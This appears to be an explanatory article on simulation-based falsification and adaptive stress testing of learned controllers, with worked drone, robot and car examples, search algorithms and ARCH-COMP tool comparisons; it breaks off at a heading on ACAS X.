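# Simulation-based falsification and stress testing of learned controllers

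## What is being tested, and what counts as an unanticipated failure?

Simulation-based falsification and stress testing are methods for finding failures in an automatic control system before it operates in the real world. An engineer runs the controller in a simulator, and an algorithm chooses the disturbances it faces, such as a gust, a sensor error, a push or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The algorithm revises its choices from run to run until the controller fails or the computing time runs out. Engineers have applied these methods to aircraft collision avoidance systems, automated cars and robots.

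The methods matter most for learned controllers. A learned controller, or policy, is a program, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions and is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. An engineer can tell very little about what it will do in a crosswind by reading its millions of numerical weights. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls a system a black box when its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about. A tester can still search a black box for failures by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs.

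### The parts of a test

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a controller to keep ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics, walking while it is shoved, as described in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The controller receives the speed and tilt of the body, the position and speed of the joints, its own previous action and 108 measurements of the ground around the robot. It returns a target position for each joint, which a short piece of conventional control code turns into motor torques. ANYmal's motors work through springs and are hard to model, so in the simulator a second neural network computes the torques. The system under test is the learned controller together with the models of the hardware and software around it.

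The simulator keeps a state s, a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one instant. It computes the next state by a rule that Corso and colleagues write as s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)), where x(t) is the disturbance at time t. A disturbance is anything the search may vary during a run, such as wind, sensor error, a push or another agent's move. Chaining the steps gives s = f(x) for the whole run, where x is the sequence of disturbances and s is the resulting history of states. The controller and the environment stay fixed from run to run, so the same disturbances always produce the same states. The adversary is the search algorithm or trained agent that picks the disturbances.

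The number of possible runs grows quickly when the adversary can act repeatedly. If it can act every half second for 20 seconds, and each time either does nothing or pushes from one of eight directions, there are about 10^38 different runs. A planned list of tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Some of those runs are far more plausible than others, and the disturbance model represents this as a probability distribution p(x) over disturbance sequences. *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* (2026) applies horizontal pushes to simulated robots at random moments, five seconds apart on average. Each push changes the robot's speed by 0.5 metres per second, which for a 12-kilogram robot is an impulse of 6 newton-seconds. Because the timing is random, the chance that another push follows within a second is about 18 per cent. Rudin and colleagues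 push their robots every ten seconds, by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction. Both settings were used for training, but a tester could use either as a disturbance model, and only the first would allow two pushes within a second.

Corso and colleagues say p(x) can come from expert knowledge or data, and a single test may mix the two. Rudin and colleagues took the size of the sensor noise from measurements on the real robot. Their figures for the pushes look more like round numbers that someone picked.

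The last part is the specification, which states precisely what the system must always or never do. For the robot, it might require that the body never drop below 0.2 metres during the whole 20 seconds. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a notation for claims about how signals behave over time, partly because a computer can then score each run. The robustness score here is the smallest value of (body height − 0.2) during the run. If the body sinks to 0.27 metres and recovers, the score is +0.07. If it sinks to 0.15 metres, the score is −0.05 and the run counts as a failure. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

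One recorded run can refute a claim that a bad event never happens. But if the claim is that the robot will eventually reach the door, with no deadline, no finite run can refute it, because the robot might still get there later.

### Training and testing in one simulator

Rudin and colleagues trained their controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Thousands of simulated robots walk at once, earn reward for following a commanded speed, lose some for collisions and jerky movement, and start again when they fall. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty for uneven ground on a single workstation. Each robot gets its own ground friction coefficient, between 0.5 and 1.25, along with noisy sensors and the pushes. This is domain randomization, which means training under randomly varied simulator settings so that the controller tolerates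 differences between simulation and reality. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes randomizing dynamics (masses, joint friction, contact forces) from randomizing visual scenes (lighting, textures, backgrounds), a distinction that matters for controllers that use cameras.

The simulator used for training is also the natural place to test the controller, because it already contains the robot, the terrain and the pushes, and a simulated fall breaks nothing. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adds that simulated experiments are repeatable, cheap and faster than real time. Training can leave rare failures for the test to find, because reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, an average over all the random draws, and a fall that happens once in a million walks barely changes that average.

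Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's modelling errors and corner cases. If the simulated foot grips in a way no real foot does, and the controller's gait depends on that grip, tests in the same simulator will not reveal the problem.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues separate three things a tester may want.

Falsification is the search for any disturbance sequence x for which f(x) violates the specification. The search doesn't use the disturbance model, except for any limits the tester sets on the size of a push. It can therefore return an implausible sequence, such as six hard shoves from the left in two seconds. Corso and colleagues still value falsification for discovering unknown failure modes and for finding the regions in which a system operates safely.

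The most likely failure is the violating sequence with the highest p(x). If one moderate shove makes the robot fall while its weight is on a slippery foot, that sequence is more likely than six hard shoves. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure by treating the choice of disturbances as a reinforcement learning problem. Its result is only as good as the disturbance model. If the model applies one push every ten seconds, the double shove has probability zero and AST can never find it. The same double shove might be the most likely failure if the model randomizes the timing.

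The failure probability is the chance that a run drawn from p(x) ends in failure. Corso and colleagues consider it the important measure for acceptance and certification. The most likely failure does not necessarily indicate how large this probability is, because the most probable failing run may belong to a very small group of similar runs, while a broad family of individually less probable runs accounts for most failures.

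A search can show that a simulated system fails, but finding no failure does not show that none exists. Formal verification can show this by proving mathematically that a system meets its specification under every disturbance its model allows. It requires a white box, a system whose workings the prover can write down and analyse. It must also account for every possible execution, so it often scales poorly, as Corso and colleagues explain. Analysts can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but generally not of networks with millions or billions of parameters. Searching for failures instead trades formal guarantees for scalability, as Stanford AI Lab explains in a plain-language companion to the survey.

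Even a successful proof, like a search in simulation, applies only to the model used. If the equations leave out the battery, for example, the theorem holds for a robot whose battery never runs down.

### Four ways to be surprised

Whether a failure is unanticipated depends on what the engineers had written down or thought of before it appeared. Failures can therefore be surprising in quite different ways, and a search in a simulator relates to each differently.

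An unanticipated failure may come from a combination of factors that the simulator already models. For example, engineers might test a legged robot's controller against pushes, slippery patches and sensor noise separately, but not against a push from the left half a second after a smaller push from the right, with the right front foot on the slipperiest ground in the simulated range.

A failure can also be unanticipated because the controller responds in a surprising way to ordinary circumstances. Suppose a robot walking on flat ground with nobody near it receives a command to turn slowly left, crosses its front legs and trips. Training produced the leg-crossing without any programmer specifying it. Corso and colleagues warn that systems with learned components can have subtle, emergent failures that go undetected. The line between this kind of failure and one caused by a strange combination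 of circumstances is blurry, since every fall involves both circumstances and a response. A fair test is whether an engineer who saw only the list of disturbances would have worried.

A cause may also be missing from the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that the available motor torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under sudden load, and that simulators rarely model this. The pushed robot needs its highest torque while recovering from the shove, just when the voltage drops. Wear, heat and the flexing of supposedly rigid parts are other examples. In the formula s = f(x), the voltage drop is in neither x nor f, so a search over x cannot reproduce its effect unless some modelled disturbance happens to imitate it. Engineers already know about this voltage drop, but other missing causes may be things nobody has thought of.

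Finally, the specification may omit a harm. For example, a robot is shoved, flings out a leg to catch itself, and hits the shin of the person who pushed it. The run still scores well above zero because the robot's body never dropped below 0.2 metres. The simulator may have computed the blow correctly. A search guided by the score isn't directed towards such runs, and if it reaches one by accident, the run is recorded as a success. An engineer who watches the replay might notice the harm. In that sense testing can expose missing requirements, as Stanford AI Lab observes, but an engineer has to identify them because the score doesn't measure them.

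People often use "unknown unknown" for all of these, although the phrase properly means a cause or kind of failure that nobody had listed before it appeared. The broad use hides whether a search could find the failure. Strange combinations and strange responses are within the space that a search explores. Missing causes are outside it because the simulator doesn't contain them, and missing harms are outside it because the specification doesn't forbid them. The claim that simulated testing uncovers unknown unknowns can therefore be true of strange combinations and responses but false of missing causes and harms.

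### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry has a related scheme in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, meaning hazards that arise although no part has broken. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The standard calls the circumstances that lead to the mistake a triggering condition and the poor perception a performance insufficiency. It also includes insufficiencies of specification, such as an incomplete rule about following distance, and notes that either kind may be known or unknown at a given time.

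The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number them as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) reports that one of the standard's methods for the unknown hazardous scenarios of Area 3 is to vary scenario parameters systematically or at random. Falsification is a more purposeful version of this method, and each failure it finds moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. The paper stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so emptying much of Area 3 may remove little danger if the remaining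 scenarios are common or severe. There is also no agreed way to measure what remains. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but contains no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

The four kinds of surprise do not fit the table equally well. A strange combination clearly belongs in Area 3. The robot that trips while turning on flat ground fits less well, because everyone knew the scenario and would have put it in Area 1. A missing harm is misclassified in a similar way, because the specification defines hazard wrongly and the scenario therefore counts as not hazardous. A missing cause does belong in Area 3, but varying the parameters of a simulator that lacks the cause will not reveal it. For surprises that remain at release, the standard relies on field monitoring.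 According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, manufacturers must define the monitoring process before release and reconsider the risk evaluation if a previously unidentified hazard or triggering condition turns up in use.

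## How does a search find a failure that random testing misses?

Random testing means drawing disturbances from the disturbance model and running the simulator until a failure occurs. When failures are rare, as they can be for a drone holding its height in gusty air, this takes many runs, and knowing only that a run passed doesn't help decide where to look next.

The drone's height error e, in metres, starts at 0 and follows e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + x(t). At each step the controller removes a fifth of the error, and a gust x(t) adds to what is left. The gusts are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 m. The run fails if e(10), the error after ten steps, is above 0.7 m.

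Following the rule through ten steps gives

e(10) = x(9) + 0.8 x(8) + 0.64 x(7) + … + 0.8⁹ x(0),

so an early gust has mostly faded by the end. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. Its variance here is 0.01 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … + 0.64⁹) = 0.01 × 2.746, or 0.0275, which makes the standard deviation 0.166 m. The limit of 0.7 m is therefore 4.22 standard deviations from zero, and a normal variable exceeds that with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Random testing needs about 83,000 runs per failure on average. At one second per run, that is 23 hours.

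A pass/fail result doesn't show how close a run came to failing. If two runs pass, one with a final error of 0.5 m and the other with 0.1 m, the first came much closer to failing, so a small change to it is more likely to cause a failure. The robustness score measures this difference, and search algorithms try to lower it.

### From a requirement to a number

As with the walking robot's body height, the worst moment decides the score of an "always" requirement. If a drone must always keep more than 2.5 m away from a person and d(t) is the distance at time t, the score is the smallest value of d(t) − 2.5 during the run. Distances of 6.0, 3.1, 2.7 and 4.4 m give +0.2. (A score of exactly zero settles nothing, since it lies on the boundary.)

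Requirements are usually more complicated than this, and signal temporal logic (STL) supplies rules for scoring them piece by piece. STL is a version of temporal logic for signals that take real-number values, such as distances and speeds. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules, which amount to the following:

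| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| h(t) ≥ 0, for some measured quantity h | h(t) |
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A, during a time window | the smallest score of A in the window |
| eventually A, during a time window | the largest score of A in the window |

Suppose the drone must always stay more than 2.5 m from the person and must come within 1 m of its landing pad at some point in the first 20 seconds. In one run it gets no closer to the person than 2.7 m, which scores +0.2, and passes 0.4 m from the pad, which scores +0.6. Both requirements must hold, so the run gets the smaller score, +0.2. In another run the drone hovers 5 m from the person and never gets closer than 3 m to the pad. These distances score +2.5 and −2, so the run fails with a score of −2.

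Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem, in which the search looks for the disturbance sequence x that gives f(x) the lowest score and stops as soon as a score is negative.

A standard test problem simulates a car with an automatic transmission. The search chooses the throttle and brake over time, and the requirement is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe each run by ten numbers, seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards produces a top speed of 119.6 within the window, a score of +0.42. Full throttle at all seven produces 120.2, a score of −0.21. The car fails only if several throttle settings are near their maximum together while the brake stays almost off. If four throttle settings each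 had to be in the top tenth of their range, a random draw would meet that condition about once in 10,000 tries, and less often with the brake condition included.

One moment in the run usually determines the score, because the rules take minima and maxima. In the car example, changing the throttle after the 20th second does not change the score. This weakness affects every search described below.

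A subtler problem arises when a requirement combines quantities with different units. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. An "if A then B" requirement means "not A, or B", so the score is the larger of two numbers. In a run where the engine reaches 3,400 rpm and the car reaches 30, those numbers are 400 (3,400 − 3,000) and 5 (35 − 30). The score stays at 400 even if the car reaches 34, so the search gets no credit for raising the car's speed until it has brought the engine below about 3,000 rpm. Corso and colleagues note that a tester can rescale the quantities to a common range, but must know their ranges beforehand.

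### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is a random walk that drifts towards low scores. It simulates a disturbance sequence x, records the score, then changes x slightly to get x′ and simulates that. If x′ makes the system fail, the search ends. Otherwise, x′ replaces x if it scores lower. If x′ scores higher, it still replaces x with probability exp(−β × increase), where the algorithm raises β during the search. With β = 5, the walk accepts an increase of 0.2 about 37 per cent of the time. With β = 50, it accepts the same increase about once in 22,000 tries. Accepting increases early in the search lets the walk leave a local minimum, where every small change raises the score although a much lower score exists elsewhere.

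The search is easy for the drone, whose score is 0.7 − e(10). Raising the last gust by 0.1 m lowers the score by 0.1. Raising the first gust by the same amount lowers the score by only 0.013, because the controller has nine steps to correct for it. The score has no local minima, so the walk moves steadily toward lower scores.

Simulated annealing only needs the simulator to take a disturbance sequence and return one number, which suits a manufacturer who wants an outside tester to examine a system without seeing its internal state. However, the algorithm must adjust the whole sequence at once. Ten gusts are ten numbers, but a horizontal push in any direction every half second for 20 seconds is 80 numbers. Corso and colleagues call the exponential growth of the search space with the length of the run the biggest drawback of such methods. Also, if all nearby sequences score the same, the acceptance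 probability is exp(0) = 1, so the algorithm accepts every step and moves at random.

The tester must also decide how finely to divide time. A disturbance that changes only every five seconds cannot trigger a failure that requires rapid oscillation. *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Aerts, Tong Minh and colleagues, 2018) makes the time division part of the search. According to Corso and colleagues, an outer search uses simulated annealing to choose the number of points in the disturbance sequence, and an inner search looks for the lowest score at that length.

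Evolutionary algorithms need just as little information. They simulate a batch of sequences, keep the best, and produce the next batch by recombining and slightly altering those.

### Bayesian optimisation

Some simulators take minutes or hours per run, so a random walk is wasteful because it discards most of its earlier results. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a surrogate, a statistical model of the score that is fast to evaluate, to all the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for any untested disturbance sequence. The uncertainty is small near the sequences already simulated and large far from them.

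Suppose the surrogate predicts +0.5 for sequence A, give or take 0.1, and +0.8 for sequence B, give or take 0.5. A looks closer to failure on the prediction alone. A common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty, which gives +0.3 for A and −0.2 for B, so the algorithm simulates B. It adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and chooses again. The search therefore covers both regions that look dangerous and regions where it has little data.

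Like simulated annealing, Bayesian optimisation needs only a score per run, and it works even when the simulator returns a slightly different score each time. Gaussian processes, however, handle long disturbance sequences and large numbers of runs badly. To address this, Corso and colleagues describe a two-level method in which one surrogate models the whole space coarsely and others model promising regions in detail. A Gaussian process in its usual form also assumes that neighbouring sequences have similar scores, which is false where the score jumps, for instance when the car changes gear.

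A surrogate can also approximate the system itself instead of its score. FReaK records a few runs and fits linear equations in transformed variables to them. Because the equations are linear, it can compute every state reachable under them and then solve for the run with the lowest score. It tries the corresponding disturbances in the original simulator. If the system does not fail, FReaK adds the new run to its data and refits the equations.

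### Growing a tree of runs

Both methods so far treat a run as a single unit. If a drone gets into serious trouble by step 6 and then recovers, the search cannot return to step 6 and try something else. Path-planning methods can do this because they build failing runs from reusable segments. The best known is the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which robotics researchers developed to plan movements.

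The tree starts from the initial state. In each round, the algorithm picks a random target state, finds the nearest state in the tree, tries some disturbances from there, and adds the resulting state. Suppose the drone's tree contains errors of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 m at step 6, and the random target is an error of 0.6 m at step 7. The nearest state is the 0.4 m error. A gust that adds 0.2 m brings the error to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52 m, and the algorithm adds this state as a new branch. Later rounds can extend that branch without searching again for the gusts that led to it.

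Stanford AI Lab reports that RRT found failures of an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The failures required complicated movements by the leading car that ordinary sampling would rarely have produced. Corso and colleagues describe a variant, used on such a system, that starts from a collision and grows the tree backwards in time to find earlier states that could have led to it. This variant takes more computing but was better at finding rare failures.

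This approach requires much more from the simulator. The algorithm must be able to read the full state and return to an earlier one, either by loading it directly or by replaying the same disturbances from the start, which works only if nothing else in the simulator is random. Even then, the tree can grow badly. Most randomly chosen targets may be states that no disturbance can produce, such as a drone 5 m off its height after one step. The algorithm then keeps picking the same few states at the edge of what is reachable and gets no closer to the targets. One remedy is to penalize states that have repeatedly failed to produce a new branch. The measure of "nearest" can be misleading too, because a parked car and a car moving at 30 metres per second may be at almost the same spot but have very different futures. Long runs also need very large trees.

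### Reinforcement learning

An adversary can use reinforcement learning to learn a second policy, which maps the current state of the simulation to a disturbance, rather than search for a single sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. The adversary's reward is higher the worse the system does. For example, it might learn to push a walking robot whenever the robot's weight is on one leg.

The adversary uses one rule at every step, so it does not have to store a separate choice for each, which helps with long runs. Reinforcement learning can also handle randomness outside the adversary's control by averaging over it, and it only needs a simulator that can reset and step forward. However, Corso and colleagues warn that training can take many simulations and can be brittle, meaning that small changes in its settings can ruin it.

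The search often gets its score only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to tell which disturbance caused the failure. A recent tool called CRLFal monitors the system during the run and rewards the adversary at each step according to how much the system's latest behaviour contributes to breaking the requirement. Adaptive stress testing is a related method whose reward also favours likely disturbances.

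### How the tools perform

Engineers usually run these searches with existing tools. Breach and S-TaLiRo, two MATLAB toolboxes from 2010 and 2011, established the usual workflow. The engineer supplies a simulation model, a temporal logic formula and the permitted range of each input. The tool represents each input signal by a few values at fixed times and interpolates between them. It then runs the model, computes the robustness score and passes it to an optimiser. S-TaLiRo's optimisers include simulated annealing. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python counterpart in which users can replace both the scoring code and the optimiser.

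The clearest comparison of such tools comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for software that tests or verifies control systems. In its falsification category, each tool gets ten attempts to find a violation of each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers report how many attempts succeeded and how many simulations the successful ones took.

In the *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), random sampling failed to find a violation of the speed limit of 120 in any of ten attempts. CRLFal found one in all ten, after 30.7 simulations on average, using inputs that stay constant for a few seconds at a time. ForeSee, a tool built on Breach, succeeded in eight attempts, after 472.6 simulations on average. ARIsTEO and ATheNA, both built on S-TaLiRo, never succeeded, although ATheNA's developers had studied the model and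 given their search a hint to keep the throttle high and the brake low. FReaK did not take part in 2026, but a year earlier it needed only 4.8 simulations (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*).

Two of the benchmark systems contain neural network controllers. In one, the network holds a levitating magnet at a commanded position, and the search chooses the commands, which lie between 1 and 3. Whenever the magnet is off by more than 0.005 plus 3 per cent of the command (0.065 for a command of 2), it must return inside that margin within 2 seconds and then stay there for one second. A variant loosens the 3 per cent to 4, which gives 0.085 for the same command, and another requires the magnet to follow a prescribed path in its first three seconds.

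In the other system, a recurrent neural network, which has internal memory, controls a steam condenser. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run, and the search can vary the system's single input only between 3.99 and 4.01.

The table gives successful attempts out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those attempts. The ForeSee figures come from 2026 and the FReaK figures from 2025. ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation, and the organisers carried its 2025 results over to 2026. LLM-Falsifier is the method of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, who limited each attempt to 100 simulations.

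| Requirement | FReaK | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, 3 per cent | 10 (2.0) | 10 (72.9) | 10 (366.9) | 1 (97.0) |
| Magnet, 4 per cent | 10 (30.9) | 9 (326.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Magnet, prescribed path | 10 (192.3) | 0 | 0 | 10 (1.0) |
| Steam condenser | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the magnet with the 3 per cent tolerance, random sampling also succeeded ten times out of ten. It took 38.6 simulations on average, fewer than ForeSee, ConBO-LS or ATheNA, which averaged 198.3. Roughly one random command signal in 39 makes this controller fail, and when failures are that common, a more sophisticated search helps little. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ConBO-LS, which tests all the requirements for a system together and begins with 100 sampled points. However, loosening the tolerance by one percentage point was enough to defeat it, and the change more than quadrupled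 ForeSee's average.

On the steam condenser, by contrast, only FReaK found a failure in 2025. ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee and ConBO-LS found none in any attempt. FReaK was absent in 2026, and no tool found a failure that year. An engineer who had used any of those five tools could have concluded, after 15,000 simulations, that the controller was sound. Networks that no tool has falsified may likewise still have failures. In 2025 the organisers added five synthetic models, built from recurrent networks to be hard to falsify, and no tool found a failure in one of them, SB2.

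Unlike all four families, LLM-Falsifier uses a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, to propose the next disturbance. The prompt contains the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, the last ten attempts with their scores, and the moment that determined each score. It found failures fastest on 14 of 21 requirements, and on six of them its first proposal caused a failure every time. A numerical optimiser could not be expected to do that because it has no information before the first run, whereas a language model can infer from the names "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle would probably break a speed limit.

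But an engineer would guess that too. The method succeeded in one of thirty attempts on the magnet's two tolerance requirements and the condenser, where the names offer few clues. It did break the prescribed-path requirement at once, and its lower limit of 100 simulations put it at a disadvantage. Still, the results suggest that this kind of search works best on failures a person could have predicted. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the language model's training data may have included them or advice about them.

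Khandait and colleagues declared no winner in 2026, as in 2025. *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification* (2020) tested four optimisers with three ways of computing the score and similarly found that the best choice changes with the model. An engineer with a new controller therefore cannot tell in advance which search will work, so it makes sense to run several.

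These numbers may not apply to large learned controllers. The magnet and condenser searches each vary a single input signal, whereas a tester of a walking robot may vary pushes, friction and sensor noise together. Counting simulations also favours tools that do a lot of computation between runs, which is reasonable when each simulation takes minutes or hours. But on a simulator that runs 4,000 robots at once, the drone example's 83,000 random runs would take just 21 batches, so a search would be worthwhile only for much rarer failures.

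### Which failure comes back?

Random testing needed 83,000 runs to find the drone's failure because it drew gusts from the disturbance model. Falsification keeps only the limits on each gust, say about 0.7 m in either direction. Even without an optimiser, drawing each gust evenly from that range makes the drone fail in about 15 per cent of runs, because it produces many more of the gusts that almost never occur under the disturbance model.

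The simplest sequence that breaks the specification is nine steps of calm air followed by a single gust of just over 0.7 m, which is seven standard deviations from the mean. A search that only needs to find some failure could stop after finding this one.

The most likely failure looks quite different. For independent normal gusts, the density of a whole sequence is proportional to exp(−S / 0.02), where S is the sum of the squared gusts and 0.02 is twice the variance of one gust. The most likely failure is therefore the one with the smallest S that still brings e(10) to 0.7. The solution makes each gust proportional to its weight in the sum for e(10), which gives x(t) = 0.255 × 0.8^(9−t). From first to last, in metres, the gusts are:

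0.034, 0.043, 0.053, 0.067, 0.084, 0.104, 0.131, 0.163, 0.204, 0.255.

Each gust is somewhat stronger than the one before, but the largest is only about two and a half standard deviations, so none would be alarming on its own. The error grows from 0.21 m at step 5 to 0.44 m at step 8 and 0.70 m at step 10, because each gust arrives before the controller has recovered from the last. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a JuliaCon talk that accompanied a textbook, gives a similar aviation example, in which a series of observation errors misleads a collision avoidance controller until two aircraft collide.

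For the growing gusts, S is 0.178 and the exponent is −8.92. For the single gust, S is 0.49 and the exponent is −24.5. The density is therefore higher for the growing gusts by a factor of exp(15.58), about 5.8 million. Sequences sampled evenly from the range tend to contain several large gusts, so their density is typically more than 10³⁰ times lower than that of the growing gusts.

The three results suggest different repairs. An engineer who saw only the single jolt might dismiss it as impossible weather or make the controller react more strongly to sudden errors. The growing gusts are more useful because they indicate that the controller removes only a fifth of the error per step, which lets small errors accumulate.

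Testers can steer a search towards plausible failures by including the disturbance model in the quantity it minimises. Corso and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first uses the ordinary score until a run fails, then prefers failing runs with higher density. The second subtracts λ times the density from the score in every run, where the tester chooses the weight λ. The second is often easier to optimise, but the result depends heavily on λ. If the drone's tester uses the logarithm of the density, the best sequence can be calculated exactly and ends at e(10) = 0.0275/λ. With λ above 0.039 that is less than 0.7 m, so the search returns a safe run and reports no failure, although failures exist. With λ = 0.01 the sequence ends at 2.75 m, which is a failure, but the last gust alone is 1 m, or ten standard deviations. For driving tests, a cruder method is to penalise simulated road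 users who break traffic rules.

All these rankings depend on the assumption that gusts are independent. Real gusts often come in clusters, and a model that included this would make the growing sequence more probable and the isolated jolt less probable. Under any disturbance model, a search guided only by the robustness score can return an implausible failure, so someone has to check whether each result is plausible.

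## How does adaptive stress testing find the most likely failure?

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method of the same name (AST) and applies it to a new collision avoidance system for aircraft. A tester can nearly always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no automated car could avoid it. AST therefore looks for the most likely failure.

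### From a constraint to a reward

Each search starts from a fixed initial state, and the problem is to

maximise p(x(0) | s(0)) × p(x(1) | s(1)) × … × p(x(T−1) | s(T−1)), subject to s(T) being a failure.

Each factor is the disturbance model's density for one disturbance, given the simulation state at that moment. Multiplying the factors assumes that each disturbance depends on earlier ones only through the state. Clustered gusts still fit this form if the state includes the current weather.

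Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards without a separate constraint, so Lee and colleagues build the requirement that the run end in failure into the reward. At every step before the last, the adversary receives log p(x(t) | s(t)). If the run ends in a failure, the adversary then receives a bonus R, which is zero or more. If the run ends safely, the adversary loses d, the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing.

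The logarithms of the factors add up to the logarithm of their product, which is larger whenever the product is larger. All failing runs get the same bonus, so the one with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. The bonus and the miss distance matter only when the algorithm compares a failing run with a safe one. Let L(fail) be the summed log-likelihood of the most likely failure and L(safe) that of a safe run. The failure gets the higher total only if

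R + d > L(safe) − L(fail),

and this must hold for every safe run the simulator can produce.

Suppose two aircraft pass 3,000 feet apart in an uneventful encounter with density 10⁻⁵, while the most likely collision has density 10⁻¹⁸. The logarithms are −11.5 and −41.4, so the collision scores higher only if R + d exceeds 29.9. With no bonus and the distance in feet, d is 3,000 and the collision scores far higher. If the tester enters the distance in nautical miles, d is about 0.5 and an uneventful run scores best. The drone's tester made the same mistake by giving plausibility too much weight.

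Lee and colleagues require only that the gap be "sufficiently large". (Their derivation ends by replacing the sum of logarithms with the product of densities while leaving the bonus and miss distance unchanged. The two expressions are not equal, but they rank the failing runs in the same order.) A tester doesn't know L(fail) in advance, so the penalty for a safe run is infinite in theory and usually very large in practice. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a constant of 10,000 when testing a small neural network that balances a pole on a cart, and treats the miss distance as an optional term that guides the search.

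### Searching over random seeds

Lee and colleagues received the collision avoidance software as a compiled program. It kept an internal state between calls that they could not read or reset, so they could not use methods that work directly on states, such as the rapidly exploring random tree. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random number generator.

A pseudorandom number generator produces numbers that look random but follow entirely from a starting value, the seed. At each step the search supplies a seed. The simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model, advances by one step, and returns the likelihood of the disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the list of seeds used so far identifies the current state, even though that state is hidden, and replaying the list from the start restores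 it.

The algorithm that chooses the seeds is Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play the board game Go. It builds a tree in which each node is a list of seeds, and every run passes through these stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the first node, the algorithm picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this seed in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to the node and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed there. The second term favours seeds with few tries, and the constant c sets how strongly.
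2. **Widening.** There are so many seeds that an algorithm which always tried new ones would never learn much about any of them. It draws a new seed at a node only while the number already tried is below kN^α. With the values in the aircraft study, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.
3. **Rollout.** When the run reaches a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it as a node and finishes the run with random seeds. Since the simulator turns random seeds into draws from the disturbance model, this part of the run is ordinary random testing.
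4. **Update.** The algorithm uses the rewards to revise Q for every seed chosen within the tree. It also keeps the seeds of the best run so far, because that run often comes from a rollout and the tree alone would not preserve it.

The result is a list of seeds that reproduces the best run exactly.

Searching over seeds lets the method test systems whose internal state is hidden, but it makes the search less precise. Seeds 41 and 42 produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot take a run that nearly failed and make one gust slightly stronger. It can only draw a new seed. The tree also stays shallow. In 2,000 runs, the rule allows about 320 different seeds for the first step, and if the algorithm spread its runs evenly, it would try each one only about six times.

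Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that the method can treat the system under test as a black box, but the simulated environment around it has to output how likely each disturbance was.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

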